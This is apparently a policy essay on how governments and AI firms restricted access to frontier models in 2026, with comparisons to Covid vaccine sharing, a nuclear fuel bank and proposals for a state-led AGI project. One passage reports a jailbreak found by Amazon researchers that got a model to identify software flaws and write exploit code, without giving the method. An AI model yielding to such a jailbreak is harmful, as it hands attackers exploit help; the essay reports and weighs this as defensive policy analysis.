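| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Export control letter | Nobody, then about 100 organisations for Mythos 5 | 18 days | A way around Fable 5's safeguards |
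| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June | None (a White House request) | About 20 organisations | Until July | Hacking ability close to that of Mythos |
| Early testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, September | None (a White House request) | American government testers | About three weeks | American agencies should test first |

### Anthropic picks its own partners

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic feared that attackers would use the model to find and exploit flaws too, so it withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access to let them start repairs first. The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project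 Glasswing* (2026) include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

Anthropic then wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos. The White House told Anthropic it objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic replied that compute was "not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Officials issued no order, but the objection delayed the expansion by about a month. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, roughly twice as many as the White House had opposed. They came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project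 Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of close work with the US government beforehand, so officials may have influenced the list.

### The June executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security the same day, giving agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A participating developer gives the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before any other outsider, then works with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get access next. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency, decides which models qualify, using a classified test of how well they can hack.

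The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rules out any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. An early draft would have made government reviews mandatory, and a later one allowed 90 days for them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The order could widen access as well as delay it. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to help federal agencies, local authorities, and businesses such as rural hospitals and community banks get AI security tools, including the strongest models "where appropriate". But it set no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as lawyers noted in Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

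### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Ten days later the Commerce Department moved from requests to an order. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so the order shut down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is meant for vetted security teams.

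The directive followed a report from Amazon, a Glasswing partner. Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that made Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then ran the same test on older and weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model it tested could write the same code, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so rivals and officials could check it.

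The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs a licence for a particular export. It was the first known use of export controls on a specific frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the directive's legal basis was doubtful. The regulation that Commerce cited concerns military intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the directive covered everyone except US citizens and lawful residents. Export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code, and the department had previously said that potential access to a technology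 is not a release.

The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a laboratory asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. An early analysis in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, found the government's legal theory at least plausible on its face. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June.

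The models came back in stages. On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of about 100 companies and federal agencies (Quartz, 2026), about half as many organisations as in Glasswing. The letter's wording extended the permission to the listed organisations' foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). A Singaporean engineer at a listed company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but an American at an unlisted one could not, even though the directive had never applied to Americans. Fable 5 returned for everyone on 1 July.

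Commerce lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. It promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with the testing, and a "significant" amount of computing power. The government gained better access than it had before the dispute without buying anything.

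### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

In late June two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that no American developer had received such a request before a launch, and cites a source who said the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own tests were less alarming, since the model found the beginnings of attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one.

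OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it gave officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback. About 20 organisations received access. OpenAI did not disclose their names or what kinds of organisation they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, so outsiders could not judge whether the choices were fair.

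OpenAI opened GPT 5.6 to everyone in July, after more testing by the Commerce Department's AI centre. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* described this as a green light, and a White House official objected. "No such permission is required or granted", the official said, adding that companies decide when to release their models.

That is legally correct. But two weeks before OpenAI's limited launch, the same administration had forced its competitor Anthropic to withdraw its best models, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a request. OpenAI may not have acted only out of fear, since it had reportedly been discussing the release with officials before Anthropic's shutdown. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Other critics pointed out that companies had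 nowhere to appeal a decision against them.

### Britain's testers lose their place

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, usually before release. It has no legal right to see American models and relies on voluntary agreements with the developers. On 1 September Anthropic for the first time launched a model, Mythos 5.1, without giving the institute early access, and told British officials that no organisation outside the United States had access.

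Three weeks later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models. The White House's cyber office had asked both companies to withhold them from the institute until American agencies had finished testing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a US official who explained that "they're American companies" and said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes a request, though some early accounts made it sound like an order. The institute had tested another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. If there was a consistent policy, it probably made foreign testers wait for American agencies to finish without excluding them permanently.

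On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would again test models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the institute was by then working on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Britain also has a practical interest in using such models, because two government pilots with frontier AI found more than 1,000 possible security weaknesses. Narayan was confident about the arrangement but said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on another country's technology.

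### What became of the framework

The framework that the June order called for exists, but the public cannot read it. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline but declined to describe the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials then presented the framework to invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it.

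*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes parts of the framework, based on accounts from people at the meetings. It applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it, and log who does. The sources did not know who would count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one. A month later, *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) quoted one source as saying that the definition of a covered model amounted to "you know what I mean".

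This vagueness matters most to companies that were not invited. Some in the industry feared that they would stay out of the reviews because they did not know enough to join, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. In Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. One alternative in Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

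In September, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a separate accord. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) describes it as a promise by companies to police themselves, with outside experts in the development process who can raise the alarm. In December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These commitments concern how companies control their models and do not specify who may use them.

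Officials no longer seem to routinely approve individual customers. In October Anthropic expanded its own vetting programme, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. But the June order still lets officials help choose the first trusted partners for each covered model. The framework is secret, so outsiders can't check how often they do so.

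### The government as a customer

The government also uses these models. In April the White House was moving to give federal agencies access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026), and agencies were among the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber office was also drafting a plan in May for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state or local governments used them. If adopted, the plan would let the military decide which commercial models civilian bodies, such as a city's planning department, could use.

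Buying a model does not settle what the buyer may do with it, which is why the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon did not accept a supplier's limits on its operations, and it threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies prioritise national defence orders. The Act could plausibly have made Anthropic serve the Pentagon before other customers, but it is much less clear that it could have made Anthropic remove its restrictions, because that would mean forcing the company to supply a different product.

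After the contract talks broke down, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March and began looking for other suppliers (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, so contractors that had no dispute with the company also lost access to its products. Anthropic sued, and the case was still unresolved in June. According to the Lawfare analysis, the label is legally dubious.

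Other agencies sought exemptions from the Pentagon's decision within weeks, while the White House considered an executive order to bring Anthropic back into federal use. Mythos had given the government a strong reason to want Anthropic's products, which probably limited how far it could punish the company.

### Does holding a model back help?

Supporters of limiting access argue that it gives defenders time. Mythos made finding flaws quick, but people still have to confirm each one, report it and distribute a fix. Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards. On that forecast, defenders would lose their head start between December 2026 and June 2027.

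Few defenders got the head start. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced security tools, so the 200 members of Glasswing were at most about one in a thousand. Counting members understates the benefit, though, because Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others use. For most partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If Microsoft repairs Windows, a small clinic can install the repair without access to Mythos.

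The harm to competition is harder to avoid. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, were launch partners, while a start-up competing with them had no equivalent tool. Price was also a barrier. Once the free credits ended, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, four to five times what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6's strongest version.

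Government involvement in choosing partners adds a political risk. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that officials could use the process against companies in conflict with the administration, and Anthropic was in such a conflict when Trump signed the order. There is no public evidence that officials admitted favoured firms to the GPT-5.6 preview or kept out disfavoured ones, but the list of partners is secret, so such evidence would be unlikely to surface.

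Foreign open-weight models limit what these controls can achieve. The American framework excludes open models and relies on developers' cooperation. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for China's leading open models. Customers who lost access to Fable 5 could still use Kimi, which Anthropic said could do everything in the Amazon report that had alarmed officials. If Anthropic is right, the shutdown protected very little. Restricting Mythos Preview was easier to justify, since Anthropic knew of no publicly available model that could do the same.

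It is therefore better to test whether a model gives attackers something they can't already get elsewhere than whether somebody has found a jailbreak. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have proposed scoring jailbreaks on this basis, along with how many kinds of attack a technique allows, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could discover the technique. Amazon's finding would have scored low on what it added for attackers, which suits Anthropic, but governments could adopt the test and do the scoring themselves.

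### Would a public owner keep fewer people out?

A state-owned developer would probably restrict its strongest models at least as much. Officials in 2026 worried about hacking, and a publicly owned Mythos would have been just as useful to hackers. Governments have also restricted powerful technologies they owned, including nuclear information and the accurate GPS signal.

Private companies push for release because they earn money from it. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that approval by officials was "not our preferred long term model", and a co-founder of Anthropic went to see the commerce secretary about lifting the controls. General access returned within weeks in both cases. A public laboratory might earn nothing from additional users, who would also take up computing capacity, so its managers would have less reason to argue with security officials.

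A public owner could also restrict access more quietly. Outsiders learned about the June directive because Anthropic announced it the same day, journalists obtained the letter and a company went to court. The Commerce Department had to find a law that arguably applied. A government that owned Fable 5 could have closed the service with an internal instruction, without anyone having to decide whether answering a question counts as an export.

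Anthropic also did not publish detailed criteria for choosing the first Glasswing partners or tell the British institute why Mythos 5.1 was off limits. A legislature can place duties on a public body that customers can't place on a company. It could require the body to publish who has access and why, as the INCITE programme does for time on American supercomputers. It could also set a deadline for any restriction and let rejected applicants appeal.

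None of these duties requires public ownership, because Congress could attach them to any government restriction on a private model. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Under such a process, Fable 5's users would have been no worse off in June, and they would have known the reasons for the restriction.

Public ownership would most help people whom companies have little commercial reason to serve. The June order can only encourage developers to give rural hospitals and local utilities access to powerful security models, while a state that owned such a model could provide access directly and pay for the computing. Whether it would do so depends on which part of the state is in charge. The universities behind Apertus published everything, though their model was never among the most dangerous. An intelligence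 agency that owned a model like Mythos might prefer to leave some software flaws unrepaired so that it could use them against other countries.

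## When is it enough to share what an AI produces?

A government that limits its strongest model to a few approved users can still share what those users make with it. That can be enough when people everywhere need the same thing, nobody can easily cut off the supply, and the people who need it help decide what gets made. These conditions can hold for a medicine but not for a general assistant, because each user brings questions that nobody else could have answered in advance.

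In the simplest case, a drug-discovery example from Seger and colleagues, a few licensed scientists run a model that could also design poisons, and anyone who is ill can get the medicines. In the 1940s, the US Atomic Energy Commission similarly kept control of its reactors but supplied hospitals with radioactive isotopes.

### The case for sharing only the results

The main argument for sharing only what an AI produces is safety. Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and even a hosted model may have weak ones, as Amazon's researchers found with Claude Fable 5. Patients can benefit from a drug developed with AI without anyone giving them access to a model that could help design a toxin.

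The argument for withholding a tool is weaker if outsiders can build it themselves. Google researchers withheld the code for a technique that clones artistic styles because they feared people would use it to mislead viewers. Seger and colleagues recount that one person reproduced the technique with an open image generator in 11 days and published the result.

Sharing outputs also takes much less computing than sharing access to the AI. Suppose South Korea lent the 512 processors behind its free AI service to a drug-design project for a month. The public would lose the chatbots for that month, but if the project produced a successful drug, giving it to ten million people would take no more computing than giving it to a thousand.

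Outputs can also reach people who would never use the model. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, according to Dennis and colleagues, but a vaccine works without it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They count only goods or services that a person is actually in a position to enjoy, so a free chatbot account would not count for a farmer with no electricity. They leave the method open, so people could benefit by using the technology, through their government, or through a share of the money.

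Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also use the history of forceps to show how badly an outputs-only arrangement can work. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births. They hid the instrument for more than three generations and used it only on their own patients. Those patients benefited, but other women and babies went on dying in births where forceps might have saved them. A Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, made a similar device public in 1723, and within a decade forceps were standard practice.

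Whether sharing outputs is enough depends partly on what people are owed. A reliable supply of medicines may satisfy a government that wants healthier citizens, but it will not satisfy one that wants to control its own technology. Dennis and colleagues treat these goals as separate reasons for sharing AI, and many disagreements about outputs are really about which goal matters more.

### Who got the Covid vaccines

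The Covid-19 vaccines from Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech contain mRNA, genetic instructions for making part of the virus, which prepares the immune system for infection. The US government spent at least $31.9 billion on these vaccines up to March 2022, according to *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023). About $337 million went to research and development before the pandemic, $2.4 billion to research and development during it, and $29.2 billion to buying doses.

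This money gave Americans priority. In August 2020, the government ordered 100 million doses from Moderna and secured the option to buy 400 million more, according to the contract published by the US health department (HHS 2020). Under a separate deal, it would own the first 100 million doses Pfizer made and could buy another 500 million, according to Security Magazine's *US signs contract with Pfizer to produce 100 million COVID-19 Vaccine doses*. Together, the contracts covered up to 1.1 billion doses, enough to give everyone in the United States two doses with more than 400 million left over.

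The US government owned the doses but could not give them to other countries. The Moderna contract allowed their use only in the United States and in places such as embassies and military bases, because the law that protected manufacturers from lawsuits applied only there. The contracts with Pfizer, AstraZeneca and Janssen had the same clause, according to MSNBC. The European Union negotiated contracts that allowed donations if the receiving country accepted the same liability terms, according to Think Global Health. The US government later signed another contract with Pfizer that allowed use abroad.

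In the first four months of vaccination, 87 per cent of doses went to high-income and upper-middle-income countries and 0.2 per cent to low-income ones, according to *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*. *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity* reports that by the end of 2021, rich countries had vaccinated 75 to 80 per cent of their people and the poorest countries fewer than 10 per cent.

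COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021. By October it had shipped 311 million, according to *COVID-19 Vaccine Boosters*. Lalani and colleagues cite estimates that an mRNA dose costs between $1 and $3 to make. Making the missing 1.7 billion doses would therefore have cost at most $5.1 billion, about a sixth of what the United States spent, so money was probably not the main obstacle. Rich countries, with 14 per cent of the world's people, had bought 51 per cent of the doses in advance.

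Two modelling studies estimated how many deaths this caused, and their results look very different. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* attributes about 156,900 deaths to COVAX's failure to reach its target of vaccinating 20 per cent of people in the countries it served. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* found that more than half of Covid deaths in 20 poorer countries in the early months of vaccination were avoidable. The second study assumed that those countries could have vaccinated as fast as rich ones did, which would have needed far more doses and many more staff to give them.

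The second study also estimated that between 6 and 50 per cent of the deaths would have been avoided if the same number of doses had arrived as early as they did in rich countries. A promise to share an AI's outputs would therefore need a delivery date as well as a quantity.

### The dispute over the recipe

Many poorer countries wanted to make the vaccines themselves. A manufacturer needs permission to use the patents, and it also needs know-how, the practical details of production that patents usually leave out.

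The US government's rights depended more on what it had paid for than on how much. Pfizer-BioNTech received $20.4 billion, nearly twice as much as Moderna. But the government had bought doses from Pfizer without paying for the research behind them, so it had no rights to the company's intellectual property, as an official told NPR (2020). It had a much stronger claim to Moderna's vaccine, which the company developed with NIH. In a long patent dispute, Moderna still contested the role of three NIH scientists.

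The campaign group Public Citizen argued in *Sharing the NIH-Moderna Vaccine Recipe* that a 2020 development contract already gave the government the power to share Moderna's methods. Some officials replied that the contract's data clauses did not oblige Moderna to hand over everything. Outsiders could not settle the question because the government had blacked out much of the published contract.

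Moderna pledged not to enforce its patents against other makers of Covid vaccines during the pandemic, one of several company pledges described in WIPO's *Intellectual Property and Technology Transfer for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2023). A promise not to sue does not by itself give other makers the know-how to produce a vaccine. The US government also licensed some of its technology to a pool run by the World Health Organization (WHO), but not until 17 months after American regulators first authorised the vaccines, and the licence included no mRNA patents.

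In 2021 the WHO backed a different approach, a technology-transfer hub in South Africa where a local company, Afrigen, would learn to make mRNA vaccines and then train manufacturers in other countries. Neither Moderna nor Pfizer-BioNTech shared its methods, so Afrigen's scientists worked from published information. They had made a laboratory version of Moderna's vaccine by early 2022, but the rush for Covid doses ended before the hub could supply any. In 2025, staff at the WHO and its American regional office were still assessing where to invest in the technology (de Jesus Lopes de Abreu, Mpande and colleagues, *Investment Opportunities for mRNA Technology in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*).

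Other companies did share their recipes. AstraZeneca licensed its vaccine to the Serum Institute of India, which became COVAX's main supplier. When infections surged in India in spring 2021, the Indian government held back exports to vaccinate its own people first. The licence had moved control of the supply from one country to another, but most countries that relied on COVAX still had no say over it.

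Sharing the recipe in 2020 might have shortened the hub's work by years, but new factories would probably still have come too late for most of 2021. Early doses would have saved more lives that year, while the recipe would have been more useful for the next pandemic.

The choice between sharing a model and sharing only its outputs is easier when the AI designs drugs, because the recipe is one of the outputs. A public owner could publish a new drug's structure and the best way to make it without releasing the model. Sharing only the finished pills would give up this advantage without improving safety.

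Funders can also write access terms into a contract before they pay. American research grants usually have no such terms, according to Lalani and colleagues. CEPI, a nonprofit that pays for vaccine development, required Novavax to charge reasonable prices and to negotiate supplies for a global distribution body. Novavax then committed 1.1 billion doses to COVAX. But its vaccine was not ready until the end of 2021, so the better terms did not help people during the worst months of the pandemic.

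### Nuclear fuel without the means to make it

Nuclear power is a closer match for a dangerous AI model, because the machines that make the fuel can also make material for a bomb. They enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the type that splits easily. Most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, but the same machines can reach about 90 per cent, which is suitable for weapons. A country that buys its fuel gets the electricity without gaining the ability to enrich uranium.

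Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy peacefully, without discrimination, and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The article does not mention enrichment, and governments have argued ever since about whether the right includes enrichment. Dennis and colleagues use the treaty as an example of safety rules that improved security but left a lasting inequality between countries with nuclear weapons and those without.

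A country's supply of nuclear fuel can be cut off for political reasons, so it may want its own enrichment plant even if it doesn't want weapons. In 2010 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, approved a fuel bank to remove this reason for building one. An American charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gave $50 million, and governments contributed about $100 million. The bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2017 and received its uranium in 2019.

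A country can buy from the bank if its supply has failed and it can't get fuel any other way. It must accept IAEA inspections and pay the market price, but it doesn't have to give up its right to enrich. The bank holds about 90 tonnes of enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large reactor, while the world has more than 400. The uranium hasn't been made into fuel rods, so a buyer would still need a company to make rods that fit its reactor.

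On the IAEA's board, no government voted against the fuel bank, but six abstained, including South Africa and Brazil, which enriches its own uranium. Some developing countries feared that guaranteed fuel would become an excuse to press them to give up enrichment.

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in accepting the bargain. It gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, gave $10 million to the bank, and runs its reactors on imported fuel. Iran took fuel from Russia for its reactor at Bushehr but refused to stop enriching. Iranian officials pointed to Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France in which Iran had taken an indirect stake in the 1970s. Iran received no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution. Iran had a share in the company but no access to its product, as was the case for Singaporeans with Anthropic in June 2026.

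Iran's refusal is weak evidence that the offer was unfair. Iran enriched some uranium to 60 per cent, far above the level a power station needs, so distrust of suppliers can't be its only reason for refusing. But the Eurodif history made its distrust harder to dismiss.

An AI version of the fuel bank might hold a copy of a strong model and enough reserved computing to run it. If a provider cut off a country for political reasons, an international body could give that country hosted access without releasing the weights. But a stored model would be out of date within months, whereas stored uranium lasts for decades, so the body would need a steady supply of new models from the same governments it was meant to protect people against.

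### Weights, hosted use, outputs and cash

The table compares four things that an owner could share.

| Question | Weights | Hosted use | Finished outputs | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the provider withdraw it? | No, once someone has a copy | Yes, within hours | It can stop the next delivery | It can stop the next payment |
| Can the holder adapt it to needs the provider doesn't know about? | Yes, with enough skill and computing | Partly, by choosing what to ask | Rarely | Yes, if somebody sells what they need |
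| Who sees the holder's data? | Nobody else, if the holder runs the model | The provider | Usually nobody, unless the output is made to order | Whoever makes the payment, but only enough to pay it |
| How easily can someone misuse it? | Most easily | Less easily, because the provider can monitor and block users | With difficulty for a medicine, easily for a list of software flaws | It gives no new abilities, though officials may steal it |
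| What does one more person cost? | Almost nothing for the copy, plus a computer to run it | Computing for every answer | Nothing for a published proof, $1 to $3 to make an mRNA vaccine dose | The whole payment |

Sharing only finished outputs does worst on adaptation to local needs. Seger and colleagues quote Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, as saying that nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam except the Vietnamese. He had a commercial interest, since he was defending the release of his company's image generator, but the point applies to medicines too. A foreign laboratory may never hear about a disease that affects one province, or may have other priorities.

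Cash gives people the most choice, but it helps only if someone is willing to sell them what they need. In 2021 a poor country with money could not buy vaccine doses that rich countries had already reserved. Cash would work better for something like chatbot subscriptions, which companies will sell to almost anyone.

### Objections to sharing

Dennis and colleagues note that sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI's benefits anyway. This is most plausible for chatbots. In early 2025, moderate monthly use of a leading model through a programming interface cost about $18. That was 9 per cent of monthly income per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia, but prices were falling quickly. Markets do much less for people with diseases common only in poor countries, and public funders often neglect them too. NIH put $439 million towards a malaria vaccine between 2014 and 2021, less than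 a fifth of what the US government spent on research and development for mRNA Covid vaccines in a little over two years.

Governments and companies also have little reason to share anything costly. Only five of 31 wealthy countries met the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023. Surplus outputs such as spare vaccine are easier for politicians to defend giving away than money, but there is a surplus only after the donor's own citizens have had enough. The United States promised to give other countries more than 1.2 billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine by 2023 and had delivered about 500 million by March 2022.

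Security is a weaker objection to sharing outputs than to sharing weights or computing power. Even so, a government may hold back a useful output to keep an advantage for its own industry or army. Dennis and colleagues expect governments to be most reluctant to share when an AI ability has the most strategic value, which is probably when other countries would want it most.

The most serious objection to sharing is dependence. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways sharing could become coercive. A powerful state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or a country could build its public services around a generous supply and later be threatened with losing it.

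Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that "sharing" is the right word, because it can describe a relationship of dependence and hide how much the recipients contributed. Poorer countries supply genetic material for medical research, for example, and usually don't get the resulting products in return. Wiaterek and Snoeij would rather see these countries bargain. India, a very large market for AI companies, could demand access to the best models and the means to build its own.

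A country with India's market can do this, but a small, poor one has much less to bargain with. Refusing outputs to avoid dependence also does harm, and in 2021 it would have caused more deaths. A government can accept the outputs while building its own capacity, as long as the agreement doesn't forbid it. The fuel bank sensibly lets its customers keep their right to enrich uranium.

### A medicine, a cyber-defence tool and a general assistant

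Suppose a state-owned model designs a new malaria drug. Patients everywhere need the same drug and have no use for the model, so sharing only the drug could be fair. For that, the owner would have to publish the formula and the production method and let any qualified manufacturer use them, so that no single government could cut off the supply. It would also have to allocate early doses by need. The Moderna contract gave the US government a remedy in case the company stopped making the vaccine. An agreement on a shared medicine could give every country that relies on it the same protection.

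Somebody would still have to pay for testing the drug, because a company that can't keep competitors out has little reason to. The US government spent $2.2 billion on clinical trials of mRNA Covid vaccines, and the public would probably have to pay here too. Countries with a lot of malaria would also need a say in which diseases the model is used for, because the laboratory could share every drug it made and never work on malaria.

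A tool that finds software flaws is a harder case. For widely used software such as Windows, sharing the repairs is close to fair. But a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that install it slowly may be less safe than before. They would need technical help as well as the repair.

Shared repairs don't help a hospital that wrote its own booking system, because nobody else will look for flaws in it. A public body could offer to examine the code and return a list of problems, but it would then know the weaknesses, so a foreign ministry could reasonably refuse. Dennis and colleagues suggest that sharing defensive AI carries fewer risks than some other kinds of sharing. That is probably true of a system that detects attacks, but less so of a model like Claude Mythos, which can find flaws for an attacker just as well. The fairest arrangement is probably to share repairs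 for common software and give vetted organisations hosted access to the model so they can check their own.

Finished outputs can't replace a general assistant. A government could usefully have an AI write textbooks in every language and publish them, but a tenant who wants to understand an odd clause in a lease needs an answer about that lease. A service that answers such questions on request is hosted use. The safety argument for keeping people away from the model is also weakest for an ordinary assistant, which doesn't need the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

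A provider that hosts an AI assistant can switch it off, so a country that relies on the assistant for public services also needs a fallback it controls, such as the open-weight models Kim suggests for South Korea.

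## Who would be let into a single state-led AI project?

Under the best-known American proposals, a few hundred researchers, the officials in charge and the security agencies would get access first. Contractors and allies would get partial access, and the public would probably wait years. Countries that paid into a joint project could get much more access if they settled the terms before the model existed.

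### The proposals

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners approved. They wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the top defence priority rating for AI supplies, so that suppliers would fill the project's orders first. The recommendation set no terms on who could use the resulting AI.

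Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had described such a project in more detail a few months earlier in "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading American companies would merge their efforts, more or less voluntarily, in a joint venture with the government. The arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. He argued that no start-up could keep its model weights from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what would become the most powerful weapon in the world. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the same argument about spying and asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company.

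No single state-led AI project existed by December 2026. The US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, and officials compare the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission to the original Manhattan Project. But the mission pays scientists to use AI and does not try to build a frontier model. In July 2026 the department chose the mission's first 278 research projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to 虎嗅's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them and companies only 19.

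The Cairo Review judged in mid-2026 that the United States was not close to formally nationalising its AI companies. It listed four things that could change this: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learned about too late, military dependence on private models, and a Chinese breakthrough.

### Who gets in, and when

The table shows who would plausibly have access at three stages. It is based on Aschenbrenner's account where he gives one, and otherwise on the history of nuclear energy and GPS.

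| Group | While the project builds the model | While officials use it mainly for defence | Once they think the danger has passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core researchers | Weights, at a secure site | Weights, at a secure site | Weights, if they keep their clearances |
| President and project leaders | Control | Control | Control over releases |
| Security agencies and armed forces | Early testing | Hosted use, before anyone else | The strongest models |
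| Other departments | None | Outputs, such as software repairs | Hosted use |
| Contractors | The part each one works on | The part each one works on | Licences to build civilian products |
| Close allies | Some research, if they contribute | Outputs, and perhaps a say | Hosted use |
| Other companies | None | Older models | Hosted use, through the contractors |
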